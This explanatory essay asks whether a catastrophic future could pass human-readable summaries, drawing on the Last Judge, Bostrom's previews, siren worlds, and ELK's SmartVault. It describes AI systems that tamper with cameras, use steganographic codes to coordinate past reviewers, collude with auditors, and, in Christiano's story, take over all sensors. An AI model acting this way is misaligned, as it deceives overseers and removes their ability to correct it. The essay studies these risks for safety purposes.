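# Could a catastrophically bad future pass every human-readable summary of it?

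## What it means for a future to pass a summary

People often approve things they cannot inspect in full. A shareholder votes on a merger after reading a few pages about it, and a minister licenses a power station based on a safety report. Philosophers, and later AI safety researchers, have asked how badly this can go wrong. The most general form of the question is whether a future could be catastrophically bad and still look acceptable in every description short enough for a person to read. The question becomes urgent if people start choosing among machine-generated plans that nobody can follow from start to finish.

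In an ordinary example from May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a 1,037-page budget bill by one vote. According to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025), the final version reached the floor at 10:40 in the evening. Members had eight hours overnight to read it, or about 28 seconds a page. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill and later learned that it would stop the states from regulating artificial intelligence for ten years. The New Republic's *MTG Shocked by Terrible AI Rule in Budget Bill She Voted For* places the passage on pages 278 and 279. Greene wrote that she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there." Mike Flood of Nebraska made a similar admission about a clause that limited judges' power to hold people in contempt, although a committee had advanced that clause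 three weeks before the vote. The Senate later struck the AI provision by 99 votes to 1, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

Greene approved a bill containing a provision she thought was bad, because she did not know the provision was in it. This is a problem whether or not she was right about the provision.

### The terms

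A *world-state* is a full description of how things are or will be, far too long for a person to read. A *summary* is any description short and plain enough for a person to read, such as a score, a video, a dashboard or the answer to a question. The *reviewer* is the person or group who approves or rejects a world-state based on its summary, and a world-state *passes* when the reviewer approves it. In the House example, the world-state describes the country as it would be under the new law. The bill's text was a drastically shortened version of that description, but it was still too long to work as a summary.

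Whether a future passes a summary depends on the reviewer as well as the text, and more detail does not always help. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps by themselves), notes that a supervisor who approves only a high-level plan cannot catch an error in one low-level command, while one who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the "approval fatigue" that sets in when an agent keeps asking for permission and its user stops looking closely. They also note that experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, which makes the plan a summary in the sense used here.

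*Selection pressure* is how strongly a search or training process favours whatever scores best on the summary. If a planner draws one plan at random and the reviewer likes its summary, the pressure is slight. If a program generates a billion plans and keeps the one whose summary the reviewer likes best, a plan that looks better than it is has a billion chances to turn up and be chosen.

How much that gap matters depends partly on what the reviewer looks at. In *outcome-based oversight*, the reviewer judges a system by the results it produces or predicts, without following how it gets them. In *process-based oversight*, the reviewer judges it by whether each step makes sense to them. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, illustrated the contrast in a 2022 essay with an AI that advises a business. The outcome-based version learns from returns and comes to favour decisions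 that look good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates decisions that a human supervisor, after a thorough evaluation, expects to be good. Engineers relied on process in this sense when they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding them. Ought objects that the available outcome measures do not fully separate "things seem good" from "things are good", and that a strong enough optimiser will exploit the difference.

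*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns foresight into a training method. The AI is rewarded for each step according to the step's immediate result and how useful an overseer, who does not see the later consequences, expects it to be. A long scheme that the overseer cannot follow therefore earns nothing extra. The paper acknowledges that such a system will not learn excellent strategies that people fail to understand, and that it still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of a bad step. Process-based oversight still depends on summaries, because the overseer's understanding of a step is itself a short description of it.

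### The weak and the strong reading

"Could a terrible future pass every summary?" can mean two quite different things. On the *weak reading*, for any summary rule that people fix in advance, some terrible world passes it. On the *strong reading*, one and the same terrible world passes every summary that could be written of it. If *s* stands for a summary rule, *w* for a world-state and *s(w)* for the summary that the rule gives of that world, the two claims are:

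- Weak: for every *s* there is a terrible *w* such that the reviewer approves *s(w)*.
- Strong: there is a terrible *w* such that for every *s* the reviewer approves *s(w)*.

The strong claim implies the weak one, but not vice versa. Logicians call the mistake of inferring the strong claim from the weak one a quantifier shift. *The Quantifier Shift Fallacy*, a teaching page at the University of Arkansas, gives the example that every class at a university has a teacher, but it doesn't follow that one teacher takes every class. The same is true of summaries. A brutal dictatorship whose people are rich and long-lived might pass a dashboard of incomes and life expectancy, and a free country in the middle of a famine might pass a questionnaire about political freedom, but neither country would pass both.

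Both readings need narrowing. The weak reading is false if it covers every rule that a mathematician could define, because one such rule labels exactly the terrible worlds "terrible" and the rest "fine". Nobody knows how to carry out that rule. The weak reading is interesting as a claim about rules that people can write down and apply, such as a fixed list of measurements and questions. It is plausible for those rules, if only because there are far fewer short texts than world-states, so many worlds must share a text. This alone does not show that any terrible world has a good summary. The strong reading must be limited to *true* summaries, because a false summary could describe any world as terrible, and then no world would pass every summary.

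Even so, a simple argument counts against the strong reading. Suppose a world is terrible, and the author of its summary knows this, writes honestly, and can put the harm into words. The author can then write "this future is terrible", which is true and short enough for anyone to read. A reviewer who understands and believes that sentence will reject the world, so at least one true summary of it does not pass. The argument applies however large or intricate the world is.

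The argument also requires only that somebody know about a particular terrible world and say so, which is enough to stop that world. Refuting the weak reading would be much harder, because somebody would have to devise a rule in advance that catches every terrible world.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use a similar idea. They imagine people who judge an AI's plans by watching predicted video, and who can also ask the AI whether the video shows what is really happening. If the answer is ever "no", they can drop the plan without understanding how the deception worked. The proposal mostly keeps to questions that already have a clear meaning for the person asking, such as whether the human on camera is the same one who was there yesterday or a replacement made to look similar. This mostly avoids asking the AI what counts as "terrible", a value judgement it might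 be unable to make even if it knew every physical fact about a future. They argue that in a future that is going well, it should be obvious whether people are alive and healthy, so any doubt about this is already a sign of trouble. They grant that the approach does not cover some questions, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally, which might take concepts that humans do not yet have.

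So a defender of the strong reading has to give up one of the assumptions. The author may be ignorant, so that "this future is terrible" is true but nobody has grounds for writing it. The author may know and either lie or keep quiet. It may be impossible to convey the harm to the reviewer in words, or the reviewer may hear it described and not recognise it as a harm. Or the reviewer may receive the true sentence and be unable to tell it from false ones. Something like this last difficulty arose in the House. Brendan Boyle, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, wrote afterwards that he had brought up the AI provision during the debate, so a short, true warning was available before the vote. But opponents of a bill issue many warnings, and a member who discounts them all will also discount the one that would have changed his or her mind.

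When a bad future passes because of ignorance, dishonesty or distrust, a true and damning summary still exists in principle, and a better-informed author or a better way of checking could bring it to the reviewer. A terrible world might therefore pass every summary that someone actually writes and the reviewer believes. This is weaker than the strong reading taken literally, but it is still a serious problem. The literal version requires a harm that can't be expressed or recognized, and even that may not be enough. An author who understood the harm could still write "you would reject this if you understood it", and a reviewer who trusted the author enough would reject it. For the future to pass, either the author must be unable to identify the harm as one by the reviewer's standards, or the reviewer must be unwilling to take the author's word for it.

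### Four ways a summary can fail

A terrible future can pass only if something goes wrong in its summary or in the reviewer's judgment. The summary may omit relevant facts or contain a false statement or a hidden message, or the reviewer may misjudge a true statement.

Every summary leaves out nearly everything, so an omission is a fault only when the missing fact would have changed the decision. The abstract of a medical trial, for example, can mislead a doctor by leaving out harms, even if every statement in it is true. *Quality of adverse event reporting in phase III randomized controlled trials* (Komorowski, MacKay and Pezo, 2020) reports that trial reports often emphasise how well a treatment works over the harm it does, and that readers often judge a trial by its abstract. *Evaluating the completeness of the reporting of abstracts*, a study of ten nursing journals, found that harms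 were among the poorly reported items, even though abstracts there had improved overall since 2009.

A rolled-back odometer is a simple example of a *false statement*, since buyers use the reading as a one-number summary of a used car's condition. A report on the incidence of odometer fraud by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, gives the example of three-year-old cars whose sellers have wound the odometers back from 80,000 miles to 30,000. The buyer pays a top price and gets years of breakdowns. A later NHTSA consumer advisory says more than 450,000 vehicles are sold each year with false readings, an estimate from a 2002 study. Anyone with an independent record of the mileage can expose the fraud, but independent records don't help when a summary omits something that nobody thinks to ask about.

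A *hidden message* gives one meaning to the reviewer and another to somebody else. German job references have long worked a little like this. The law requires employers to be truthful but also not to hinder the employee's career, and Saarland University's *Employment reference letter*, a guide for students, warns that phrases that seem positive may have a rather negative connotation. According to a 2020 leaflet from the IHK, a German chamber of industry and commerce, work done "to our full satisfaction" earns only a middling grade, and an employee who "made an effort" to satisfy did poorly. Section 109 of the Trade Code, which the education website Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg reprints, forbids wording meant to convey something other than its plain meaning. The comparison is imperfect because this code is public and applicants can buy guidebooks to it. In *steganography*, which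 hides a message inside ordinary-looking text or images, observers do not suspect that there is a message. Two AI systems that shared a steganographic code could coordinate through reports that a human reviewer reads and approves.

The remaining failure is the *true statement that the reviewer misjudges*. An example from chess is the poisoned pawn, which is in full view and looks free to take, but gets the player who takes it into serious trouble. Expertise helps but has limits. Farquhar and colleagues recall the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, in which the program's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who could see the whole board, but turned out to be brilliant. Those experts undervalued a good move, but the same limit on their foresight would let a disastrous move pass as a strong one.

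An informed and honest author's summary contains no false statements, hidden messages, or omissions that the author knows to be decisive. A reviewer can still misjudge the future from a perfectly accurate summary. The sentence "this future is terrible" helps prevent this by giving the reviewer the conclusion, but the reviewer then has to rely entirely on trust in the author.

### Existence, selection and detection

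The subject involves three separate questions: whether a terrible world that passes every summary is possible, whether anything would select it, and whether an honest reporter could reveal it. People often answer one of these as if it settled another.

Existence is the easiest to establish and the least informative about risk. A single coherent example is enough, so thought experiments, mathematical arguments and cryptographic constructions are all relevant. Experience is hardly relevant, because a thousand reliable summaries do not show that a misleading one is impossible. Almost any clause one can imagine appears in some possible 1,037-page bill, but people do not worry about a clause merely because a bill could contain it.

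Selection concerns the process that picks one possibility from the rest. The New York Times reports that few House bills become law, so legislators attach unrelated measures to the ones that must pass, and leaders assemble the text at the last moment. Provisions that could not pass on their own therefore end up in the bills that members have least time to read. This can happen without anyone meaning to deceive a colleague. A siren world, the literature's term for a future deliberately built to appeal to whoever inspects it, would need either a designer or a search powerful enough to find one by chance. Evidence on how likely that is comes from mathematical models of optimisation and from observations of AI systems whose training rewards a good report.

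Detecting the clause was simple in the House, at least in principle, because anyone who turned to the right page could read it. For harder cases, the relevant evidence comes from complexity theory, which studies how much computation it takes to check a claim, from experiments with human reviewers, and from measurements of how truthfully AI agents describe their own work. A result can also bear on more than one question. For example, a cryptographic construction may prove both that a hidden fault exists and that no checker with realistic computing power would find it, while leaving open whether ordinary training would ever produce such a fault.

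Historical disasters are useful evidence about selection and detection, since they show real institutions producing bad outcomes while their documents were reassuring, and often show who knew. They are poor evidence for the strong reading, because somebody eventually managed to describe every disaster in the record.

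## Thought experiments about approving a future from a preview

The earliest thought experiments on this question began as safety proposals, in which a person would look at what a powerful AI was about to do and could stop it.

### The Last Judge

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act on the answer. He worried that this procedure might run exactly as designed and still harm people. As a possible safeguard, the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it.

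The judge gets only one bit because a judge who could send back corrections would be steering humanity's future, which the proposal was meant to stop any small group from doing. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky wrote. The same concern limits how often the team may try again. Choosing one of *N* options exerts log₂ *N* bits of influence, or about 1.6 bits for three attempts. Yudkowsky would allow that much, but thought a team should be very reluctant to go through sixteen futures (4 bits) looking for a good one. This number also measures selection pressure, because the more futures a judge turns down, the more strongly the process favours whatever judges like.

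Judging a future would be hard even if the preview hid nothing. Yudkowsky imagines a future whose rules forbid all interference with another mind, including a baby's, so infants follow their own wishes and never become human adults. The judge sees the bereft parents, reads the scholarly moral arguments for the rules, and has to decide whether this is a reason to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky doubts that a judge would answer ten out of ten such questions correctly, and also asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future at all.

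Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, explains the dilemma with ancient Greeks who invent superintelligence. If they look at the future first, they may cancel a good one because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse to look, a mistake they would have spotted at once may turn their world into paperclips. One suggested compromise is to have a lone volunteer look at the future and answer 1 or 0, in a room where explosives go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else. This would stop the programmers from adjusting the next version to their own taste, but would give the volunteer a strong personal reason to answer 1. Arbital adds that a simulated future could contain material that hacks the mind of anyone who looks at it.

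Repeated attempts bring another danger. Arbital warns that if a project needs a dozen versions, the one that finally passes is probably the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden. Rejections matter here because they are evidence about the team. If each version had the same independent chance of being good, eleven rejections would not make the twelfth any worse. Suppose a careful team produces a good design 90% of the time and a design with a hidden flaw 1% of the time, while a careless team's figures are 1% and 5%, and the judge passes both kinds of design but rejects everything else. If the team is equally likely to be careful or careless, a design that passes first time has about a 94% chance of being good. After eleven rejections, the team is almost certainly careless, and a design that passes next has only a one in six chance of being good.

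A judge can also only reject what the team offers. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that deciding what the AI should aim at is therefore as urgent with the safeguard as without it. It says that nobody can reliably tell a good aim from one that would produce something far worse than extinction.

### Bostrom's previews

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2014 book on superintelligence. He distinguishes an *oracle*, which only answers questions, from a *genie*, which carries out a command and waits for the next, and a *sovereign*, which pursues broad aims without waiting. A genie or a sovereign could have a preview function, so that it would describe the important features of the likely outcome and ask for confirmation before acting. The check has to come beforehand because a later order to stop might not work. If the genie's final goal had become carrying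 out the first command, it would ignore any attempt to cancel that command.

Bostrom also describes a fuller procedure, *ratification*, in which people review an AI's plans before it carries them out. The builders might first make an oracle that only predicts what a planned sovereign would do. The oracle could show pictures of the future and give the number of sentient beings at different times, with their average, highest and lowest levels of well-being. It could tell the life stories of several people picked at random, and point out things the operator would care about but had not thought to ask about. If the future looked ruined, the builders would scrap the sovereign's code.

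Bostrom sees some drawbacks to a preview. Factions that had agreed to accept the result might quarrel if they saw it in advance, and reviewers who could send back every draft might leave no room for surprise or growth. On balance, Bostrom still thinks a preview is wise, and suggests a simple veto that the reviewer can use only a few times before the whole project ends.

The random life stories are likely to include horrors that are common, but they can miss rare ones. If 5% of the people in a future live in agony, a reviewer who reads 100 honest biographies has a 99.4% chance of reading about at least one of them, however large the population is. If the rate is one in a billion, a population of 10²⁰ has 100 billion victims. The chance that 100 biographies include any of them is about one in ten million. A terrible future can therefore pass this check if its victims are a tiny fraction of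 a vast population, or if the reviewer reads about their lives and does not see what is wrong with them.

An honest preview can also fail through ignorance. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, points out that a genie would have to leave most of a large and complicated future out of its preview. If it has misunderstood what its user values, it won't know which details to mention. Similarly, if a builder doesn't know that a client loves the old pear tree in her garden, he will describe the new extension by its cost and floor area without mentioning the tree. If he knows how much she loves it, he will design around it. She gets a chance to object mainly when he suspects that she might mind and asks. The notes conclude that a preview likewise helps when the AI has noticed the features that might bother the user but is unsure whether they would.

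Bostrom proposes guarding against a dishonest oracle by building several, with different code and different information, and showing people only the answers on which all the oracles agree. There are many ways to depart from the truth, so oracles that cannot communicate would find it hard to settle on the same lie. Checking a random sample of answers gives less protection, because a dishonest oracle might tell the truth only where it expects someone could check. Both methods are meant to catch false answers, so neither would help against an AI that presented every future accurately but did harm by choosing which futures to present.

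### Siren worlds

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a superintelligent AI that is evil and has hidden this from its makers. They have confined it so tightly that it can only design future worlds and show them to people, each with a plan for bringing it about. If people approve a world, its plan runs and works perfectly. The AI's programming forces it to do all of this honestly.

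Armstrong calls what people use to judge a world their *inspection criteria*. These include their values, how they would explore the world and follow up their first impressions, their yardsticks for summarising what they see, and any clever scheme for finding out what is really going on. Even clever criteria are much simpler than a universe, so the AI can look for a design that satisfies them and put as much misery as possible where people using them would not find it. In a large universe, that is an enormous amount. Armstrong calls the result a *siren world* because it attracts the inspector irresistibly while hiding something hideous.

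The attraction could be subtle. In Armstrong's example, the world at first looks complicated, wrong and frightening, with a hint of something more behind it. The inspector looks further, finds patterns, and seems to gain a deeper understanding of goodness itself. The world confirms the inspector's vague ideas about a worthwhile life, and every doubt leads to a satisfying answer. A long, careful inspection would therefore leave the inspector more convinced than a quick glance.

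Armstrong then removes the AI from the thought experiment. Any siren world the AI could design is already one of the possible worlds, so a search through all of them would find it without an evil designer. Armstrong uses the AI only to make it easy to see that such worlds exist.

The argument that simple criteria leave room for misery is too quick, because a short rule can govern a very large object. The six-word rule "Nobody here is ever in agony" would exclude a great many siren worlds if a reviewer could apply it everywhere and recognise agony in every form. Armstrong allows for this by exempting criteria that are perfect and already contain a good solution to the problem of specifying human values. So the argument depends on people's actual criteria being imperfect, and on the AI being able to find a gap in them large enough to hide a catastrophe.

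With those assumptions, the argument supports the weak reading of the question, that for any summary rule fixed in advance some terrible world passes, because the AI can build a world to fit the rule. Armstrong notes that different people would fall for different tricks, so a world built for one inspector may well repel another. The argument does not show that any one terrible world would pass every true summary. In the version with the AI, the AI knows exactly what is wrong with the world it presents. If its makers could force it to say truthfully whether they would reject that world if they understood it, the world would fail inspection. Armstrong's rules require the AI to present its worlds honestly but do not mention such questions.

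This problem is harder to fix if a blind search, rather than an AI, finds the worlds. The search has no beliefs about what it finds, so the reviewer cannot question it and would need some other way to learn what a world contains.

Armstrong also considers using a summary function, a fixed procedure that reduces each world to something short, to do the inspection. The search would then find whatever passes the summary. If the reviewers add deeper automated checks and then a brief look of their own, the search will find worlds that pass all three. This point is sound for searches that keep the top scorer. But each added check also rules out some worlds, and if it rules out a larger share of the bad worlds than of the good ones, a world picked at random from those that remain is more likely to be good than before.

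### Marketing worlds

Armstrong raises the objection that a siren world needs both misery and a vast apparatus to hide it, whereas in a good world people can simply be happy. He accepts that genuinely good worlds might therefore outnumber siren worlds, in which case even the world that best satisfied the criteria might more often be a good one.

*Marketing worlds* require no effort to conceal evil because they contain none that was deliberately hidden. They rank highest because every feature serves to impress the inspector, and they may be terrible in other respects. Armstrong compares them to wiring people's mouths into smiles, which is a more reliable way to display happiness than making people happy. People in a good world would not constantly announce their happiness in case someone was watching, so a search for the strongest signs of happiness would miss that world. Armstrong sees this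 as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Armstrong compares two superintelligences that each run a world. One looks after independently happy people and does not aggressively compel them. The other controls human-like puppets that can do anything and appear to feel anything, so convincingly that a human observer cannot tell them from real people. An observer then scores both worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know, and Armstrong asks which superintelligence will be better able to maximise its score.

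The puppeteer's world can always score at least as high as the free one, because puppets can copy anything that free people do. Puppets can also do things that free people would not, such as behaving perfectly for the observer all day. The size of any advantage depends on the scale. A scale that could detect puppets would reverse the result, but the thought experiment rules that out. One reader replied that the observer should demand the world's full design in an open format, so that other people or AIs could check what its inhabitants were. This would work if the examiners could recognise a puppet from its design, which requires an account of what makes a being a person with a life of its own.

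Another reader asked why the top-scoring world should be worse than any other world that looks acceptable. Let *A* be how good a world really is and *B* how good it seems. If *A* and *B* are unrelated among the worlds that look acceptable, the one with the highest *B* will on average be as good as one chosen at random. It may well not be the best world, but that does not make it bad. The reader added that assuming *A* and *B* are unrelated was, if anything, pessimistic, because people design *B* to track *A*.

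To answer this, Armstrong needs a further premise, that among the worlds that seem best, one can seem better still only by being worse. Armstrong's example was a world with as many bananas as possible, which will probably have no apples. A third reader gave a reason to expect this trade-off. As a world approaches perfection, real improvements become harder to find, while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy as before, so a search for worlds that make a better impression will increasingly exploit biases. This seems plausible for a powerful search, but the world it finds need not be a catastrophe, and the same reader granted that it could still be very good. Some good things also come together. A society that does everything it can to reduce infant deaths will probably have clean water, even if nobody asked for it.

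### Searching less

Armstrong's worry is about optimisation, so the proposed remedy is to optimise less. People could decide what counts as acceptable and pick at random among the worlds that qualify, instead of searching for the one that seems best. The qualifying worlds would include siren and marketing worlds, but Armstrong expects ordinary acceptable worlds to far outnumber those. Quantilizers, a later mathematical proposal, similarly choose at random from the top-scoring options.

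Another possibility is to search fewer worlds. The best of a thousand random worlds is very unlikely to be a siren or marketing world, but also unlikely to be any good, and Armstrong guesses that finding a good one would require searching at least a trillion. A reader suggested the simpler rule of going through worlds one at a time and taking the first acceptable one, which Armstrong agreed was better.

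The search could instead cover only realistic options. Suppose that people face 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect humanity's future, such as which of 25 very different AIs to switch on, or which charities to support. That gives 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, possible futures. This is far fewer than a trillion, but these futures depend on choices that people already have reason to think important, so they are much more likely to include an acceptable one than 33 million random worlds are. Armstrong requires that none of the 25 AIs be trying to produce whatever best satisfies the inspection criteria.

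A sceptical reader objected that narrowing a search does not improve what it finds, because the average small piece of the space of possible worlds contains the same proportion of good worlds as the whole. Armstrong answered that what matters is whether the search turns up any deceptive world, because one that turns up will rank first. For illustration, the table assumes that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world, and gives the expected number of each in searches of three sizes.

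| Worlds searched | Acceptable worlds expected | Deceptive worlds expected | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁹ | 0.1 | 10⁻²¹ | An unacceptable world |
| 10¹⁰² | 100 | 10⁻¹⁸ | An acceptable world |
| 10¹²² | 10²² | 100 | A deceptive world |

Armstrong recommended searching 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds in this case. The reply is correct for a search that picks the top-ranked world, because searching more worlds changes the likely winner even though the proportions stay the same. In practice, nobody knows when to stop because the two frequencies are unknown. Taking the first acceptable-looking world avoids this difficulty. On these numbers, that world has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being deceptive, however long the search lasts.

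The outcome then depends on the ratio of good worlds to bad ones among those that pass, which Armstrong only assumes is favourable. One reader took Armstrong's argument to imply that people's criteria leave out something vital, and that worlds which meet the criteria but lack the vital thing outnumber worlds that have both. The reader accepted the first claim but thought the second still needed proof. If the second is true, these bad worlds would pass without being designed to conceal anything or to impress, because nobody thought to ask about the missing thing. Accepting the first satisfactory world would give no protection against them.

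Paul Christiano, whose earlier proposal for defining good outcomes had inspired Armstrong's argument, did not see why anyone would make the process that searches for worlds more powerful than the process that evaluates them. The brute-force searches in his proposal looked for formal descriptions of physics and of human brains, not for good worlds. If the evaluator is as capable as the searcher, the criteria may still be "far simpler than the universe", but it is less clear that the searcher can find the gap in them.

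Other readers doubted that anyone could search through whole universes, since no computer could simulate them. One argued that people would instead build an AI to find worlds they would rate highly, and that this amounts to programming it to design siren worlds, even though hiding things is not one of its goals. Another pointed out that an AI whose makers had almost succeeded in giving it human values would tend to produce worlds that looked right but were badly wrong. Near misses are probably more common than complete successes, so deceptive futures might not be rare among realistic ones. Even if the 25 AIs in Armstrong's example met the condition that none is trying to please the inspector, most of the futures they offered might still be near misses.

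## Thought experiments about sensors, reports and what an AI knows

Nobody can question a blind search about the worlds it finds. But a practical planner would need a model that predicts where each plan leads, and that model may contain the fact the reviewer is missing. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded to work on the theory of AI safety, has studied how people could extract such facts from a model.

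### The SmartVault

In their 2021 report for the Center, Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. Nobody knows how to coordinate all its equipment, so the owner trains an AI to do it. A *predictor* takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera would record next. People rate predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search then covers many action sequences, and the building carries out the one whose video gets the highest rating from this model.

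Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of these might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The video would look perfect, so the sequence would get the same rating as one that kept the diamond safe. This could happen without any intent to deceive. If faking the picture is easier than stopping a skilled thief, sequences that fake it may be more common among those rated highest.

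The owner could install more cameras, have them watch one another, and tell the people rating the videos to pay closer attention. Christiano and colleagues favour such precautions but don't want to depend on them. Extra sensors might stop working as a safeguard once the AI became capable enough, and the Center wants methods that would work however capable the AI became. They also think something has gone wrong if an owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. The owner could refuse to use plans that nobody can understand, but if such plans work better, somebody else will probably use them.

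A reader of the report suggested hiding a second sensor from the AI and using it as a check. Christiano replied that the AI might work out that the sensor existed, perhaps from what it knew of the owner's past behaviour. He also described tampering that no sensor would reveal, in which tiny machines take apart the objects in the room and imitate them. If someone broke an egg as a test, the machines would produce the sound and the yolk. He offered these only as possible failures, to show that hidden sensors are not guaranteed to work. Hidden sensors would still make deception harder, which could be enough against a weaker AI.

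### Asking the AI

Another remedy is to use the predictor's own calculations. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has swapped in a fake, its calculations must somehow reflect the swap. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is their name for the problem of making the reporter's answers match the predictor's knowledge.

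To train the reporter, people need questions whose answers they already know. They could let a weak AI run the building, so that any tampering would be obvious, and label what happened. They hope that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these easy cases will also answer honestly about plans too complicated for people to follow.

However, two very different reporters would do equally well in training. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space. A *direct translator* finds the diamond's position and puts it into the categories a person uses, such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

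| Situation | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: diamond untouched | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Training: obvious theft | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Training: theft that fools the labeller | Safe | Stolen | Safe |
| Later use: theft that nobody could spot | None | Stolen | Safe |

If every label is correct, both reporters get a perfect score, and the data give no reason to prefer the honest one, the direct translator. When a labeller is fooled, training favours the simulator, because the true answer is marked wrong. If this happens with 100 labels in a million, the direct translator is marked wrong 100 times and the simulator is never marked wrong. Christiano and colleagues think people can probably manage this difficulty. Trainers could penalise only answers that a person is confident are wrong, use an AI critic to point out how the person might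 have been fooled, and recheck any label that affects the reporter unusually strongly. They consider the tie more fundamental, because it remains even when every label is correct.

They test ideas for breaking the tie with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible case where it fails. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then supply the labels. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will be fooled, so a reporter that imitates this observer will be marked wrong. But training might then produce a reporter that simulates someone who checks all 100. It would pass every test and still miss an attack that relied on physics that no human knows.

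The builder can have AI assistants teach people the physics through methods such as debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge. The breaker answers that a network trained only to predict may learn faster than people can from explanations, even with the assistants' help. The builder then proposes searching directly for the picture of the world that would let people predict best. That picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and then people could not use it to label anything.

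These cases show that the methods could fail, but they don't show that failure is likely. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce. If it produced the simulator, the diamond could disappear without the owner finding out, even though "the diamond is gone" is true, short and easy to understand. The owner would struggle to tell a reporter that would give this warning from one that never would.

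### Which questions would be enough

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues argue that honest answers to narrow, unambiguous questions might be enough to use powerful AI safely. The questions are meant to find out why a predicted future looks good. Normally, people look well on video because they have had food and shelter and a working camera recorded them. The same video could also come from a moving picture in front of the lens, human-shaped automata, actors trained to seem happy, or people with tiny computers controlling their neurons. The reporter has to distinguish the normal explanation from all the others.

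Whether an explanation is acceptable depends on what people already understand. If Bob picks 7 as a random number between 1 and 10, "randomness" is an acceptable explanation even if tiny machines in his brain swayed his choice. But if a device that has replaced part of his brain makes him say that Paris is the capital of France, "he learned it at school" is plainly false.

Such questions don't settle whether a distant future is good, so the appendix proposes a chain of delegation. A person uses the answers to judge only the next day or so, and chooses which possible future version of themselves to trust. That version chooses the next one, and so on, until a much wiser delegate can judge the long run. In the meantime, the AI has to keep people safe and save resources for them. The proposal assumes that safety is fairly easy to provide, that people are willing to wait, and that small errors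 don't add up along the chain.

This leaves a gap for what they call subtle manipulation. Suppose someone watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer, and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The person is alive, healthy and free throughout, so the narrow questions all get reassuring answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this future with many others that looked equally good in advance. If the person comes to love paperclips in only one of them, the AI should give little weight to the person's verdict in that future.

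They acknowledge that this comparison can mislead. If most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, for example, the typical opinion would be mad, and the sane opinion of people breathing ordinary air would look like the product of manipulation. They consider the idea a best guess that needs much more work. Until someone completes it, even a perfect direct translator limited to narrow questions could pass a future in which someone had gradually steered people away from everything they would have chosen.

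### A world judged by its results

The SmartVault has one owner and one camera, but in a story published earlier in 2021, Christiano described the same problem spreading through a whole society that keeps improving its sensors.

In the story, AI systems come to run factories, manage investments and design weapons. People soon can't understand why the systems act as they do, so they judge them by results. Investors look at their account balances, and generals check whether cities survive in war games. At first, this leads to some failures. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city while corrupting the messages that would have revealed the loss.

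People fix each problem by penalising the AI heavily if fraud later comes to light, auditing the auditors, and using satellites as well as messages from the city. By every available measure, people become healthier and happier. But AI systems now build the sensors, the communications and the safeguards, and nobody understands those either. People can still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

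Eventually, the systems for detecting problems fail, and no report shows the failure. Machines destroy or take over the sensors, and the records show good news forever, though by then people are either dead or powerless.

The story shows how better oversight could select for a hidden catastrophe. Each time people discover a fraud, the systems learn to avoid frauds that people will discover. For a long time, the easiest way to do this is to be honest, so the improvements in oversight bring real benefits. The outcome changes only if taking over every sensor at once becomes possible and brings the systems more reward than continuing to do good work.

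One reader asked why a security AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan to take over the cameras. Christiano agreed that people would train systems to explain such risks, and that this would work if people could understand the demonstration. But in the story they can't, and the plan doesn't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out all the catches, perhaps because it depends on interactions that only machines can work out, or because a proper test would cost too much. Another reader asked why the AIs all seemed to be on the same side. Christiano replied that they compete constantly, as the marketing systems of rival burger chains would, but that many of them would do well in a world where people were deluded, so they might not need to conspire.

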